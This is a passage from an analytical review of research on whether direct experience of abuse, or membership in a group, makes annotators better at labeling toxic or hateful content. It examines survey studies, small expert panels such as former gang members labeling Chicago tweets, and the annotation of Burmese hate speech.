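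When experience changes what a person expects or fears but teaches them nothing new about the cues, it should shift only their threshold, meaning how readily they label something "harmful". Someone used to a hostile inbox expects hostility, and someone hurt by a missed warning may prefer false alarms to missed harm. Trauma may also affect the threshold. Táíwò cites the writer Sarah Schulman's observation that traumatized people often overstate harm and treat other people's independence as a threat. Schulman offers this as an observation rather than a measurement, and she says the same of people who feel superior to others.

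Experience should make no difference when the harm is obvious to everybody. Most people would recognize an explicit death threat, for example. Experience also shouldn't improve sensitivity where there are no good cues to learn, as in guessing which angry poster will commit violence. When the cues are weak, a simple statistical rule may be more accurate than any person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between such rules and human judges, mostly clinicians. The rules did better in about half of the comparisons, and the people did better in only eight.

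| Annotator and task | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recent former, slang of their own movement | Clearly higher | Perhaps lower, from having seen little innocent use |
| Former who left long ago, or slang of another movement | Little or no gain | Perhaps lower |
| Frequent target of abuse, veiled insults about their own group | Higher, if they often learned what senders meant | Lower |
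| Target of one stalker, messages between strangers | Little or no gain | Lower |
| Victim of one fraud, the same type of scam | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Victim of one fraud, a new type of scam | No gain | Lower |
| Anyone, explicit threats | No gain | No change |

These predictions come from reasoning about how people learn, and any row could be wrong. For example, the slight gain for victims of the same scam could disappear if they learned only what everyone else already knew from public warnings.

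Moderators or researchers who have spent years talking with targets of abuse should label about as accurately as the targets do if Collins and Evans are right, but less accurately if Cercas Curry and colleagues are right. Another test, suggested by the example of the neonatal nurses, is to give outsiders a written list of the cues that insiders use. If outsiders then label as accurately as insiders, the insiders' advantage was information that a developer could have put in the guidelines. If they still do worse, either the insiders have tacit knowledge or the list is a bad one.

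The version of standpoint theory in which people have to achieve the knowledge also implies differences within groups. Women who have spent years analyzing harassment with others should recognize it better than women who have suffered equally but haven't done that work. The psychologists would expect the number of cases and the quality of the feedback to matter more than how badly someone suffered. A single devastating episode would then change a person's threshold for calling something harmful far more than their ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

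Long experience might even reduce sensitivity for some items. *Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers*, a study of competition judging, found that expertise made judgments more accurate for high-level competitions but less accurate for low-level ones, and that experts gave harsher ratings. The proposed explanation is that people discriminate best near the level they are used to, and experts are used to near-perfect performances. By the same logic, someone who spent years among violent extremists might be very good at ranking extreme material but poor at telling mildly hostile posts from harmless ones. They might also see the mild posts as less harmful than other people do, and so have a higher threshold for labeling harm.

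## Surveys comparing how people with and without the experience rate content

Researchers can test whether direct experience changes how people label harm by having many people rate online comments, asking them what they have been through, and comparing the ratings of those with and without the experience. Researchers more often ask raters only about their race, gender or sexuality. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, also asked raters whether they had been targets of abuse.

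### Targets and witnesses of toxic comments

The researchers recruited 17,280 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant rated 20 random comments from a collection of 107,620 posted on Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. They saw each comment without the surrounding conversation and rated how toxic they personally found it, from "not at all" to "extremely". The collection leaned toward the kind of comment that had divided raters in a pilot study. Only 15% of the comments got the same rating from all five people who rated them.

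After rating the comments, participants said whether they had ever seen similar ones on the sites they used, and whether they had ever been the target of them. About 77% had seen them and 29% had been targets. Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each experience was related to the odds of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic", controlling for age, gender, race, sexuality, religion, politics and several attitudes. Having been a target was associated with 1.483 times the odds, and having seen such comments with 0.780 times the odds.

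Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose someone who has never been a target rates 20% of comments as toxic, or four of the 20. Their odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An otherwise similar person who has been a target has odds of 0.25 × 1.483, or 0.371, which is a chance of 27%, or between five and six comments. Having witnessed toxic comments lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.195 and the chance from 20% to 16%, or about three comments. Either kind of experience changes a person's total by roughly one comment in 20.

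Almost everyone who has received such comments has also seen them, so the two effects usually occur together. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.16, so if a person with neither experience is at 20%, a person with both would be at only 22%. The gap between targets and people who have only seen others attacked is larger.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets may empathize with whoever a comment would hurt, and so take a stricter view of what counts as harassment. Witnesses may excuse a comment because they have seen worse, which the researchers describe as a risk of desensitization. They tested neither explanation. Both concern how bad a comment must be before someone calls it toxic, rather than whether someone notices cues that others miss. The researchers also suggest that LGBTQ+ participants may recognize language that others fail to identify.

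The questions about experience came after the rating task, so the ratings may have affected the answers, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. Someone who has just judged eight of 20 comments to be vicious may find it easier to remember receiving something similar, while someone who saw nothing wrong with them has little reason to call themselves a "target". The wording is also very broad. The question was about comments "similar to the ones you reviewed", so a person who once got a rude reply about politics could answer yes, and so could a person who had received rape threats for years.

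Other traits went with higher ratings too. Participants who said religion was very important to them had 1.840 times the odds of those who said it was unimportant, and parents had 1.330 times the odds of people without children. Higher ratings alone are weak evidence that very religious participants are better at recognizing toxic comments, and the same caution applies to the higher ratings from targets.

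When targets found a comment toxic, they were especially likely to call it a threat (1.592 times the odds), and less so an insult (1.252) or an attack on someone's identity (1.156). Very religious participants show the same order, with ratios of 1.878, 1.452 and 1.305, and so do LGBTQ+ participants. The order therefore probably has more to do with the categories than with anything people learn from abuse, such as how to spot threats.

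The study is most useful for separating experience from group membership, because it includes both in the same calculation. LGBTQ+ participants had 1.644 times the odds of other participants even after the researchers allowed for whether each person had been a target. If group membership mattered only because some groups get more abuse, that ratio should have been close to 1. A yes-or-no question is a crude measure of experience, so the ratio for identity may include some of the effect of experience. Still, being LGBTQ+ and having been a target each seem to make some difference, and a developer who recruited by identity alone would be selecting for something other than direct experience.

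### Group membership in place of experience

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues openly use crowdworkers' identities as a proxy for expertise because trained experts are scarce and expensive. They had three pools of American raters judge the same 25,500 comments on news articles. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third was neither. Each comment was judged by five raters from each pool. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

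The average differences were small. LGBTQ raters had about 1.05 times the third pool's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating. For African American raters the ratio was 1.01, which could easily be due to chance. The gaps were wider for threats, with odds ratios of 1.22 for LGBTQ raters and 1.40 for African American raters. But African American raters were slightly less likely than the third pool to call a comment an insult. The company that recruited the raters had screened them with 50 practice questions and explained the answers they got wrong. This shared training may have narrowed the gaps.

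Larger disagreements on individual comments canceled out in those averages. On about 12% of comments, the mean toxicity rating from an identity pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. Of the comments on which the outsiders and the African American raters were far apart, the outsiders rated more as toxic (7.2%, compared with 4.5%).

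The two pools may have disagreed in both directions because insiders knew which hostile-sounding phrases were friendly and which friendly-sounding ones were not. But chance could also explain this, because an average of five people's ratings is unsteady, and two pools of identical makeup would differ on many comments. An identity group was mentioned in 71% of the disputed comments, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools' averages matched, which slightly favors the inside-knowledge explanation. But comments about race and sexuality probably divide any ten people more than comments about everyday topics do.

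Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language*, also found a tiny average gap and larger gaps on particular subjects. They had 291 raters judge the racial sentiment of 5,188 tweets, most of them about Black Americans, from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). White raters' scores averaged only 0.071 points more positive than non-white raters' scores. The researchers then used software to find 12 topics in the tweets. For seven of them, the gap changed with how much of the topic a tweet contained.

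One tweet, for example, reported that a town had called a meeting after police detained a Black man who was cleaning outside his home. White raters gave it an average of 2.0 and non-white raters 0.4. The gap was reversed for a tweet by a white person about trying to fight white supremacy, which white raters scored at 0 and non-white raters at 2. The researchers chose these examples from the tweets with the most disagreement. Each tweet had about five raters, so each average may come from two or three people. Raters may also have understood the question differently, because "racial sentiment" in the first tweet could refer to the detention, which was bad, or to the meeting, which was an attempt to make amends.

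Group membership is an especially loose proxy for experience in this study. The researchers had too few raters to separate the non-white groups, so they grouped Asian and Latino raters with Black raters when comparing judgments of language about Black people.

### Beliefs as another explanation

Groups may also rate content differently because their members hold different beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts: five that were racist toward Black people, five in African American English and five containing swearwords. The raters also completed attitude questionnaires, including the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

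The higher raters scored on that scale, the less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and the less racist (−0.57) they found the anti-Black posts. The rater's own race mattered much less. Black raters found the posts more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations). The two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found those posts or, to the researchers' surprise, in how they rated the posts in African American English.

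Squaring the correlation between two variables gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, and being Black or white accounts for about 1%. The figure for race would be about 2% if half the raters had been Black instead of 13%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of beliefs, because the questionnaire and the rating task overlap. One of the five posts plays down anti-Black racism, and a rater who agrees with it will tend to score high on the scale of racist beliefs and rate the post as not racist. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, raters with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings, but the link was weaker. Experience may also affect ratings partly by changing what people believe, since somebody who has suffered discrimination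 is unlikely to deny that it exists. Sap and colleagues did not settle this, because they compared raters by identity and attitudes rather than by experience.

### Separating the comment from the rater

A high rating may come from a hateful comment, a strict rater or a question that makes it easy to say yes. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate these with a method from educational testing, where examiners face the same problem with hard exams and harsh graders. They used about 50,000 social media comments that 10,000 annotators had rated on ten questions, such as how disrespectful or how violent a comment was. Their model is

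log(p<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks answer k, such as "strongly agree", over the answer one step below it. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is. δ is how extreme the question is, since a comment has to be more hateful to count as calling for genocide than to count as disrespectful. α is how reluctant this annotator is to pick a higher answer, and τ<sub>k</sub> is how rarely people choose answer k. Software finds the values that best fit all the ratings at once.

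Sachdeva and colleagues call an annotator with a low α "sensitive". In signal detection theory, a low α corresponds to a low threshold, not a high d′ (the ability to tell two kinds of content apart). Their equation has no term for d′, so it allows annotators to differ only in how readily they give high ratings.

The researchers fitted the model separately to comments that targeted Black people and comments that targeted white people, then compared the results for 4,276 annotators who had rated both. For the typical Black annotator, the odds of moving up a step on the rating scale were 1.42 times as high when a comment of a given hatefulness targeted Black people as when it targeted white people. For the typical white annotator, they were 0.97 times as high. Individuals in both groups varied widely, and most showed no lean toward either target that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

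A further analysis of several racial groups found that annotators tended to give higher ratings to comments that targeted their own group. The effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators. Knowledge gained by suffering racism can't easily explain why white Americans do this too. Loyalty to one's own group would explain all four results, though loyalty might explain the effect in one group and knowledge in another.

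A deeper problem is that the model estimates θ, the measure of how hateful a comment is, from the same annotators' ratings. If most annotators miss a coded insult, the comment gets a low θ, and the few who recognize the code appear to rate harshly. The model adjusts well for lenient or strict annotators, but it may not distinguish strictness from knowledge that few annotators have.

Of these four studies, only Kumar and colleagues compared raters by what had happened to them, while the others compared raters by group membership or belief. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) found 63 public datasets for training programs to detect abuse. But Sachdeva and colleagues point out that many datasets don't even give the annotators' demographics. Recording annotators' experience also wouldn't help when the labels come from a language model.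 In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers labeled a test set of just under 3,000 comments, and a language model labeled the 125,000 comments for training.

Researchers designing a survey around direct experience would ask participants about it before the labeling starts. They would also ask how many abusive messages participants had received, what kinds, and how often they found out what the sender meant.

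### How much one person's ratings vary

People also disagree with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had bilingual speakers of German and English label 96 short texts as hateful or not, and then label them again at least two weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same label both times in 74.5% of cases (kappa 0.49), while two different people agreed in 64.2% of cases (kappa 0.29). Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals labeling inconsistently.

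People were slightly more consistent on the half of the texts that were in the other language the second time, so the change of language didn't cause the inconsistency. The sample is small, and individuals' consistency ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. On a yes-or-no question, someone answering carelessly should still match their earlier answers about half the time, so the person at 20.0% had probably mixed up the answer options, whose order the researchers varied.

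The wording of a prompt can also affect ratings. *Position* analyzes existing ratings of how harmful prompts to an AI model were. In 281 cases, the same person had rated two prompts that meant the same thing but used different words. On a 100-point scale, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another such request. Somebody who understood reactors would presumably have seen that the two requests were much the same, so expertise might reduce this kind of inconsistency. But the 281 cases come from only three pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves decided that the prompts in each pair were equivalent.

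The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Part of this gap may exist only because someone who gives nearly every prompt 90 or more has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have used them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

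The differences between groups look small compared with these swings. On a 100-point scale, the gap between Black and white raters on anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' study would be about 6.5 points, and the average gap in Larimore and colleagues' study would be about one point. Knowing an annotator's group, or even whether they have been a target of abuse, therefore doesn't help much in predicting how they will label a particular borderline comment.

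Over many labels, though, random variation mostly cancels out, but a consistent lean remains. A set of 100,000 labels from targets of abuse would still have the lean that Kumar and colleagues found. Noise also makes groups look more alike than they are, since people who answer partly at random resemble one another. The settled views of targets and other people may therefore differ by more than the ratio of 1.483 suggests, unless asking about experience after the labeling inflated that ratio.

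### What a higher rating means without an answer key

The ratio of 1.483 for targets of abuse is compatible with their being better than other people at recognizing toxic comments, equally good or worse. In the earlier example of three annotators labeling 1,000 posts, A flagged 105, B flagged 206 and C flagged 125, so B's odds of flagging a post were 2.2 times A's and C's were 1.2 times A's. B has the higher ratio, but only C had a clearly higher d′ than A. An annotator who caught the same 60 harmful posts as A but raised only ten false alarms, perhaps because they recognize when people are using a slur affectionately, would also be better than A, with a ratio of only 0.64.

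However, when labels are meant to describe how affected people react, the responses to a survey like Kumar and colleagues' are themselves the correct answers. Targets of abuse object to somewhat more content than other people do, so a developer who wants such labels has good reason to include them among the annotators, even without evidence that they recognize anything others miss.

When labels are supposed to be right about a policy or a fact, the pattern of disagreement gives weak evidence about whether insiders label more accurately. If insiders differed from outsiders only by a fixed shift in threshold, the gap would run in the same direction on every topic. Larimore and colleagues found that it reversed between topics, which suggests that a fixed shift is not the full explanation. Inside knowledge could produce that reversal, but so could different political values.

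In two studies, insiders did not agree with one another more than outsiders did. Larimore and colleagues found less agreement among non-white raters (an alpha of 0.34) than among white raters (0.44), and Sachdeva and colleagues found about the same agreement among Black annotators as among white ones. Shared inside knowledge might be expected to raise agreement, but neither result is strong evidence against such knowledge, because the non-white raters came from several groups and insiders who understand a comment equally well can still disagree about how bad it is.

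Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling the differences they found "bias" because they think hate speech has no clear ground truth. Yet they recommend intervening with white annotators, where needed, to bring their ratings closer to those of minority annotators, reasoning that white annotators lack the relevant lived experience. If there is no right answer, this recommendation is a judgment, possibly a good one, about whose reactions should count most. If there is a right answer, the recommendation needs evidence that minority annotators come closer to it, and comparing the two groups' ratings can't provide that evidence.

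## Small panels of insiders compared with other annotators

A small panel can label thousands of items and then explain its choices, whereas a survey collects only a few ratings from each of many people. The panel therefore gives a better chance of finding out whether insiders notice things that others miss. But with two people on each side, a difference between the sides may come from the individuals rather than from what they have lived through.

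### Aggression in tweets from Chicago

Researchers at Columbia University wanted to build a program that could detect early signs of gang violence on Twitter, so they had four people mark whether each of 1,851 tweets with images showed aggression, loss or substance use (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*). The tweets came from 173 users with apparent ties to Chicago gangs.

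Two of the annotators, whom the researchers call domain experts, came from the community. One was a Black man in his early twenties, the other a Black woman in her late twenties who did outreach for a local violence-prevention organization. The organization chose them because they used Twitter and knew the local language and gang activity. They were insiders by community and knowledge, and perhaps by direct experience, though the paper doesn't report whether either had been in a gang or suffered gang violence.

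The other two were master's students in social work, both women in their early twenties, one Black and one white. They had learned about the local gangs and their rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the users' accounts, and labeled 100 practice tweets, on which they received feedback.

| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by each student (%) | 2.9 and 4.8 | 15.9 and 15.3 | 11.7 and 17.2 |
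| Marked by each expert (%) | 13.4 and 20.3 | 18.6 and 11.8 | 12.6 and 12.3 |
| Correlation between the students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between the two pairs | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The two pairs labeled loss and substance use similarly but aggression very differently. The students gave the same aggression label to 94.3% of tweets and the experts to 86.6%, yet the experts' labels correlated more strongly with each other. The students agreed so often mainly because both left nearly every tweet unmarked. When one student did mark aggression, the other usually didn't. The rates imply that about 1% of tweets were marked by both students and about 10% by both experts.

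The experts therefore agreed with each other more than the students did about what aggression looks like, though people can agree and still be wrong. They agreed less than the students did about loss, so being insiders didn't make them more consistent in general.

The experts disagreed with the students' aggression labels at a similar rate whether or not the students had marked a tweet. Counting a tweet as marked if either member of a pair marked it, the students marked about 124 tweets, and the experts didn't mark about 20 of those (16%). The students left about 1,725 unmarked, and the experts marked about 330 of those (19%). In about 95% of the disagreements between the pairs, the experts had marked aggression and the students hadn't, but the students marked so few tweets that the experts had little opportunity to disagree in the other direction.

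### What looks like knowledge and what looks like a threshold

A researcher interviewed the experts about 60 tweets that at least one of them had labeled differently from the students. Their explanations often referred to things that the students could see but not interpret. For example, throwing a gang's hand sign up shows affiliation, while throwing it down shows disrespect. One expert recognized a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and send out, which helped her decide that the tweet was about loss. Both experts immediately recognized a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed.

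Hand gestures mattered most for the labels. The pairs disagreed about aggression on 42% of the 572 tweets that showed a hand gesture, but on fewer than 9% of the rest. A gesture made neither student significantly more likely to mark aggression, so the experts were using a cue to which the students gave little or no weight. A lower threshold for aggression doesn't explain this, because it would only have led the experts to mark more of the tweets that the students found nearly aggressive.

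The experts may not have given the cue the right weight. A gang sign shows which gang somebody belongs to, and whether that counts as aggression depends on how the word is defined. Patton and colleagues gave the experts no definition because they wanted to learn one from them, so some of the gap may come from the two pairs of annotators using different definitions. The experts also disagreed with each other on 29% of the tweets with gestures.

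A student can recognize a handgun as easily as anyone, yet the pairs disagreed on 44% of the 164 tweets that showed one, and again it was nearly always the experts who saw aggression. That looks more like a difference in threshold than in recognition. The researchers suggest that a missed threat is a minor inconvenience for a student but could have lethal consequences for people the experts know. They also suspect that the students played down aggression to avoid reinforcing stereotypes about Black communities, since their training had asked them to think about race and their own position. The experts may therefore have had a low threshold, the students a high one, or both, but the researchers tested neither explanation.

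The experts did not mark every category more readily than the students. When the pairs disagreed about substance use in a tweet that showed a joint, the students had marked it in about 95% of cases. Perhaps the experts found a joint too ordinary to mark, much as people who had witnessed toxic comments rated comments as less toxic in Kumar and colleagues' study. A lower threshold only for aggression fits the suggestion about lethal consequences, since overlooking a joint is unlikely to get anyone killed.

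In the interviews, the experts admitted that they had sometimes picked the wrong category by accident. On average they finished within 48 hours of receiving the data, and the researchers think this speed may explain the mistakes. The interviews covered only about a tenth of the disagreements, and people who explain a label afterwards may find a better reason than the one they had at the time.

The study has no set of correct labels to check against, and the researchers doubt that one exists. To tell whether the experts were right about the 330 or so tweets that only they marked, someone would have to find out what the writers meant, or how rivals interpreted the tweets, without asking the experts.

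Still, after training on only 50 tweets, a simple program that knew what was in each picture could predict much better than chance where the pairs would disagree. A developer could use such a program to send experts only the likely disagreements. Hiring more students wouldn't achieve the same thing, because a majority who ignore a gesture would outvote the few who understand it.

### Former gang members as teachers

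The same Columbia group had earlier worked with people who definitely had direct experience. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes hiring two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs and recently finished a violence-prevention program. The men wrote interpretations of 185 tweets, and the researchers used these interpretations to train social work students.

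At first the young men left out much of what they knew, because they didn't think of it as expertise and couldn't tell what was common knowledge. The researchers had them work through tweets alongside people who didn't know gang culture, and it became obvious what they had left out. The neonatal nurses also needed help to explain how they recognized infections. A developer who just sends insiders a labeling form may get labels that reflect their knowledge but never learn what that knowledge was.

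The young men could spot aggression in tweets that looked harmless. Gang members sometimes call marijuana by the name of a rival they claim to have killed, so a tweet about "smoking" someone with an ordinary first name can be a boast about a murder. A clapping-hands emoji can stand for a shooting. The young men could also tell when a tweet only seemed aggressive. One tweet appeared to deny involvement in a killing, but they recognized it as a line by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Frey and colleagues say that without such help they would have wrongly coded many song lyrics as aggression.

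A lower threshold for aggression could explain why the young men added aggression labels, but not why they also removed some. They apparently knew something the other annotators didn't, and anyone can check some of that knowledge, such as which songs a rapper has recorded.

The students could also learn some of what the young men knew. One student worked out the meaning of a tweet that neither young man had interpreted, in which emojis replaced several words. From the young men's earlier interpretations, the student knew that "clapped" meant shot and "lacking" meant being caught off guard, and concluded that the writer was telling people not to go out unarmed. This supports Collins and Evans's view that outsiders can acquire an insider's understanding, although experiments that supply outsiders with background test it more directly. The students continued to need help because conflicts between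 gangs changed constantly.

Frey and colleagues believe that involving young people with gang experience makes labels more accurate, but their study couldn't show this because it judged student annotators by how well they matched the interpretations of two young men with that experience. The young men were therefore right by definition. They also sometimes contradicted each other, and the researchers conclude that a post may have no single right interpretation.

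The only measured improvement was in identifying parts of speech. The researchers built a program for this with the help of the young men's interpretations, and it labeled 89.8% of words correctly, compared with 81.5% for an existing program designed for Twitter. Part of that gain surely came from building the program for these particular users' writing, regardless of who interpreted it.

#### How far insiders agree about a threat

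A larger group of insiders disagreed widely about the same posts. For *When Twitter Fingers Turn to Trigger Fingers* (2019), Patton, Pyrooz and colleagues interviewed Black and Latino young men in Chicago who were or had been in gangs. (The paper gives the number of participants as 17 but reports 31 interviews and 31 sets of ratings.) The young men read 15 tweets by Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member who was killed in 2014. The researchers then scored each interpretation as venting (0), an insult (1), a challenge (2) or a direct threat (3).

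The researchers had picked tweets they thought were potentially threatening or aggressive, but only seven of the 15 averaged more than 1. The insiders saw less danger than the researchers had expected, the reverse of what happened between the domain experts and the students. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a few tweets would alarm hardly anyone. One proposed a "session", and another was about taking drugs.

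The young men disagreed about even the most threatening tweet, in which Barnes wrote of bringing a crate of guns into a rival gang's territory. About 70% took it as a direct threat, while others thought it was a rap lyric or posturing. One said he would lock his doors, and another said he knew the song and that the writer was a poser. Another tweet began with "kill" repeated three times. A third of the men took it as a direct threat, and almost as many took it as venting.

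The young men who recognized lyrics in a tweet were less likely to see a threat. Their judgment may reflect knowledge of the song, but recognizing a lyric doesn't establish what the writer meant by posting it. One participant thought somebody might quote a song specifically to send a message to other people. Direct experience seems to have given these young men a better idea of what a tweet could mean, but not of which meaning was correct. If a developer hired only one of them, the labels would depend heavily on which one.

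### Activists who labeled less as hate

The Chicago experts marked far more than the students, but insiders don't always mark more. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, had feminist and anti-racist activists label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. Unselected workers from the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower labeled the same tweets. Waseem chose the activists for their theoretical and practical knowledge of hate speech. Many may have been targets of it, but the study didn't record whether they had been.

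The activists labeled about 15% of the tweets as some form of hate speech, while the crowdworkers, by majority vote, labeled about 26%. The relative gap was much wider for racism alone, at 1.4% for the activists and 5.8% for the crowdworkers.

One likely reason is the choice of tweets. Researchers had collected them by searching for terms they associated with hate, so many would have looked hateful at a glance. Somebody who knows the subject may recognize when a person is quoting an insult, arguing against it or just swearing. If that explains the lower rate, the activists raised fewer false alarms. But they could equally have had a higher threshold, perhaps because they reserve the word "racism" for serious cases, and missed some tweets that the crowd caught. There is no answer key to show which explanation is right.

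The activists' labels agreed poorly with the crowdworkers' majority label, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.34. When Waseem kept only the tweets on which the crowdworkers were unanimous, kappa rose to 0.70. Waseem therefore proposes letting crowdworkers label everything and asking activists mainly about the tweets on which the crowdworkers disagree. The activists would have much less unpleasant material to read, but this method would miss any coded insult that all the crowdworkers overlooked, because they wouldn't disagree about those tweets.

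#### Why the better classifier doesn't settle it

Waseem also trained classifiers on each set of labels and reports that those trained on the activists' labels did better. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of items given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of items deserving a label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

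In Waseem's study, classifiers using the words of the tweets scored an average of about 91 out of 100 across the categories with the activists' labels and about 86 with the crowd's.

The activists' classifier and the crowd's classifier were each tested on tweets labeled by the same people who had supplied the training labels. A high score therefore shows that software can learn a group's labeling pattern from the words in the tweets, but not that the labels are accurate. For example, if an annotator labeled every tweet containing the word "kitchen" sexist, and no others, a classifier trained on those labels would score almost perfectly even though many of the labels were wrong.

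The five-point gap is misleading even as evidence of consistency, because the activists put more tweets in the "neither" category, which makes their labels easier to guess. Waseem's baseline scores, which match what a program would get by always answering "neither", are 77.8 for the activists' labels and 70.8 for the crowd's, a seven-point gap before any training. The trained classifiers covered 61% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score with the activists' labels and 53% with the crowd's, which leaves the activists a modest advantage.

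Part of that advantage may also come from how the tweets were selected. Activists could skip tweets they weren't confident about, and Waseem then left those out of the crowd's task too, so both groups labeled only tweets that an activist had found clear enough to judge. Waseem also treated all the activists as a single annotator to protect their privacy, so the paper gives no figure for how much they agreed with one another.

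#### A blind spot for dialect

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested classifiers trained on five datasets, one of which used the activists' labels. They compared results on tweets in language associated with Black Americans and tweets in language associated with white Americans. The classifier trained on the activists' labels marked 2.3% of the first group as sexist and 1.2% of the second. It showed no gap for racism, but it marked only about one tweet in a thousand as racist in either group. Davidson and colleagues think it had learned mostly from anti-Muslim examples, so the lack of a gap is weak evidence that it was unbiased.

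The other classifiers also flagged the Black-associated tweets more. The ratios for hate speech and abusive or offensive language ran from 1.8 to 2.7 for two datasets labeled by crowdworkers, and the ratio for harassment was 1.4 for a dataset labeled by researchers. The activists' ratio for sexism was 2.0, within the range of the other ratios. Davidson and colleagues conclude that activists may be prone to biases similar to those of academics and crowdworkers.

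Some of the gap could reflect a real difference in how much sexism the two sets of tweets contain, which nobody had labeled. Certain words are also more common in one set. When the researchers compared only tweets that contained the word "bitch", the activists' classifier flagged 35% of the Black-associated tweets and 29% of the white-associated ones, a much smaller gap. A classifier trained on labels from the two researchers who built the original collection flagged about 95% of both. The activists may have distinguished hostile from casual uses of the word much better than those two researchers did, though the tweets each group labeled also differed.

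The bias could have come from the choice of tweets rather than from the activists. Waseem had crowd labels for the same tweets, and training another classifier on those would have helped to separate the two explanations. If the activists were responsible, this would be another case of fractionated expertise, in which people skilled at one judgment are ordinary at a related one. The activists might have known a great deal about sexism without knowing how speakers of African American English use a word among friends.

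### When insiders learn from one another

Hate speech on Facebook helped drive mass violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, and moderators elsewhere could not understand it well. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) recruited eight native Burmese speakers living in the country to label Facebook posts before the 2020 election. The researchers chose these "context experts" for their knowledge of local politics and credit them with deep personal knowledge from lived experience, but that experience was of living in Myanmar and not necessarily of being a target of hate.

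The eight worked in four pairs. Each day for four days, both members of a pair labeled the same 100 posts separately, then, with a facilitator who knew Myanmar's politics, discussed their disagreements. Average agreement within the pairs rose from 68.75% on the first day to 93% on the last.

Most of that rise in agreement probably came from annotators saying "no" more often. They labeled an average of 36% of posts as hate speech on the first day and only 5% on the fourth. Given how often each person said "yes", chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement on the first day and about 90% on the fourth. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.24 on the first day and 0.31 on the fourth. Nkemelu and colleagues preferred the raw percentage because kappa can be very low when hate speech is rare, even if two people almost always agree. That is a fair complaint, but when hate speech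 is rare, the raw percentage can be high even if people agree no more often than they would by chance.

The researchers had shuffled the posts, so the later batches shouldn't have contained much less hate speech. The annotators had evidently raised their threshold, perhaps because they had absorbed the guidelines, which don't count attacks on the army or on government policy as hate speech. By that standard, the change may well have been an improvement. But the eight annotators, despite plenty of local knowledge, had begun with very different ideas of the task. On the first day, one labeled 10 posts in 100 as hate speech and another labeled 76. Each pair had different posts, but even two partners who read the same 100 posts labeled 59 and 13 of them as hate speech.

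The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show how much local knowledge helped. The clearest sign that it did help came before the labeling began, when three of the context experts reviewed the researchers' list of 128 Burmese hate terms compiled by internet users. They removed 56 because their meaning depended too much on context. Those terms would have brought in many harmless posts. The researchers also found that only some of the eight annotators knew the history behind certain posts, so they had the annotators teach one another.

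### An expert who agreed with the crowd

A recent German study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026), found hardly any difference between a domain expert's labels and those of crowdworkers. Six crowdworkers labeled comments from political parties' TikTok accounts for hostility toward immigrants. The expert then labeled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The paper doesn't mention whether the expert was an immigrant or had ever been a target of such hostility, so this is a test of subject expertise.

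The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.73. Agreement was 96.3% on comments where the crowdworkers were unanimous and 71.8% where they were split. The expert labeled 36 comments as hostile, and the majority labeled 38. Individual crowdworkers differed much more in how often they labeled comments hostile. On 200 comments that all six labeled, one called 34% hostile and another 15.5%.

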